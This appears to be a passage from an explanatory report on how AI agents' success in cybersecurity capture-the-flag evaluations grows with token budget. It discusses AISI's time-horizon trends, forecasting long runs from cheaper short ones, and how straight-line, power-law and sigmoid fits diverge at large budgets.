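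This may explain AISI's rule of thumb. For the model that went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, a line through the two points gives about 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task, 5 million for an hour and 2.3 billion for a 40-hour week, which matches the rule's thousands, millions and billions. The rule would make sense if it described the budget for solving a task reliably, and the exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 described the luckiest run. AISI does not offer this explanation, and two rounded points can't establish it.

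The 14-hour figure is the least certain of the three, because the longest challenge in the suite takes 12 hours. In May 2026, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that horizons became impossible to calculate. An ordinary logistic fit breaks down when a model solves nearly everything, because its success doesn't clearly drop at any task length. The July estimates come from a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and so produces a finite answer, but that answer depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

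### How the budget changes the trend

In February 2026, AISI estimated that frontier models' 80% time horizon under a 2.5-million-token cap had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI kept the low cap to compare models over time, but acknowledged that it understates their abilities.

For models released over the year before its July analysis, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A larger budget makes a trend steeper only if newer models gain proportionally more from it. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 15 minutes at the small budget and a newer one has a horizon of 2 hours, a gap of three doublings. If the larger budget doubles the older model's horizon to 30 minutes and multiplies the newer one's by eight, to 16 hours, the gap grows to five doublings.

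The 60% does not apply to the 4.7-month figure, because the two estimates cover different periods and models. The Decoder's article on AISI's July analysis reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. Even 91 days is much shorter than 4.7 months, or about 143 days. The July analysis includes GPT-5.5, which had already exceeded the earlier trend. It also uses only the few frontier models released within a year, so one or two strong releases could account for much of the faster growth.

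The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, concludes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that newer models could gain more from a large budget without gaining more from each doubling. It found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the rate of gain per token shows no consistent trend. If an older model stops improving at 5 million tokens and a newer one at 50 million, the newer one gains more in total even when their slopes are equal. On AISI's CTFs the slopes also increased, so both changes may have contributed to newer models' larger gains.

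### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

Long runs are expensive. A run of 1 billion tokens would cost $1,200 at $60 per 50 million tokens, the upper end of AISI's costs. AISI has therefore called for ways to estimate the results of long runs from shorter ones.

Jorgensen and colleagues report that they could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. Their Bayesian method treats a stopped run as evidence that success would have taken more than 1 million tokens, rather than as a failure. The full evaluation requires five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in total. Even 20 of the shorter runs on every task would use only about a twelfth of that.

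Ranking two models is easier than predicting what either will score at 50 million tokens. Suppose 20 runs at one challenge all fail within 1 million tokens. Under the constant-chance formula, m could plausibly be as low as 6.7 million (at 95% confidence), and almost every run would then succeed by 50 million. But the model may also be unable to solve the challenge at all, and the short runs can't show which is true. The steeper curves that Jorgensen and colleagues found make early failures even less informative. They conclude that it is hard to predict which tasks new models will become able to solve, so evaluators will still need larger budgets.

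Partial scores help somewhat in predicting later progress, though CTFs rarely provide them. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the first 20% of agents' runs on research tasks, where scores improve gradually. The models forecast the median final score no better than a simple statistical baseline. Progress came in steps between long flat stretches, and the models often predicted gains that never happened. They were better at ranking tasks by how much scores would still improve, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.69, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlation rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight.

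This suggests using runs with small budgets to choose which tasks to run again with larger ones. On CTFs, the score stays at zero until the agent finds the flag, so the forecast would have to rely on evidence from the logs, such as whether the agent had found the weakness.

*Reset-and-Discard (ReD) Improves Coverage at every Budget under Inference Power-Law Scaling* presents a way of dividing repeated attempts among problems instead of retrying each one until the model solves it. The method solves more problems for the same money and gives a cheaper estimate of how success grows with the number of attempts. It does not show what a single longer run would achieve.

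### What a straight line can miss

Different formulas can fit the same results at small budgets but predict very different results at larger ones. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) describes both log-linear and power-law returns as common and notes that there may be no consistent pattern. The next table shows three curves fitted to AISI's illustrative model, which scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The sigmoid has an assumed ceiling of 100%.

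| Budget (tokens) | Straight line | Power law | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 18% | 12% | 13% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% | 44% | 40% |
| 500 million | 48% | over 100% | 66% |

At 10 million tokens, the curves differ by at most six points, which would be hard to detect with a few runs per challenge. At 500 million, the straight line is 18 points below the sigmoid, and the power law gives an impossible success rate. A straight line can therefore predict too little improvement when success is still low. If the model had reached its limit at 50 million tokens, all three forecasts would be too high.

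When success is already high, extending a straight line usually overestimates further gains. In the three-task example, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 30 points, and another gain of that size would bring the average to 118%. METR suggests measuring high success rates by how far the failure rate has fallen, using −log10(1 − p), where p is the success rate. On that scale, GPT-5.5's rise from 91.5% to 94.0% on Cybench is a gain of 0.15 and Opus 4.8's rise from 55.6% to 74.4% is a gain of 0.24, although Opus 4.8's gain is more than seven times as large in percentage points.

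Returns can diminish even without a ceiling on the score. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured solution quality with Elo ratings, which come from comparisons between solutions and have no maximum. Every system improved throughout the range, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank.

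For comparison, the same work shows that making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 Elo points. This is because the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from a set ten times as large, and ten-to-one odds correspond to 400 points. Once a longer run gains less than this per tenfold increase in tokens, the extra tokens are better used on a fresh attempt. The tasks were not CTFs, but an evaluator who extended the early part of such a curve to 100 million tokens would have overestimated the result of one long run and might have missed that several shorter runs would do better.
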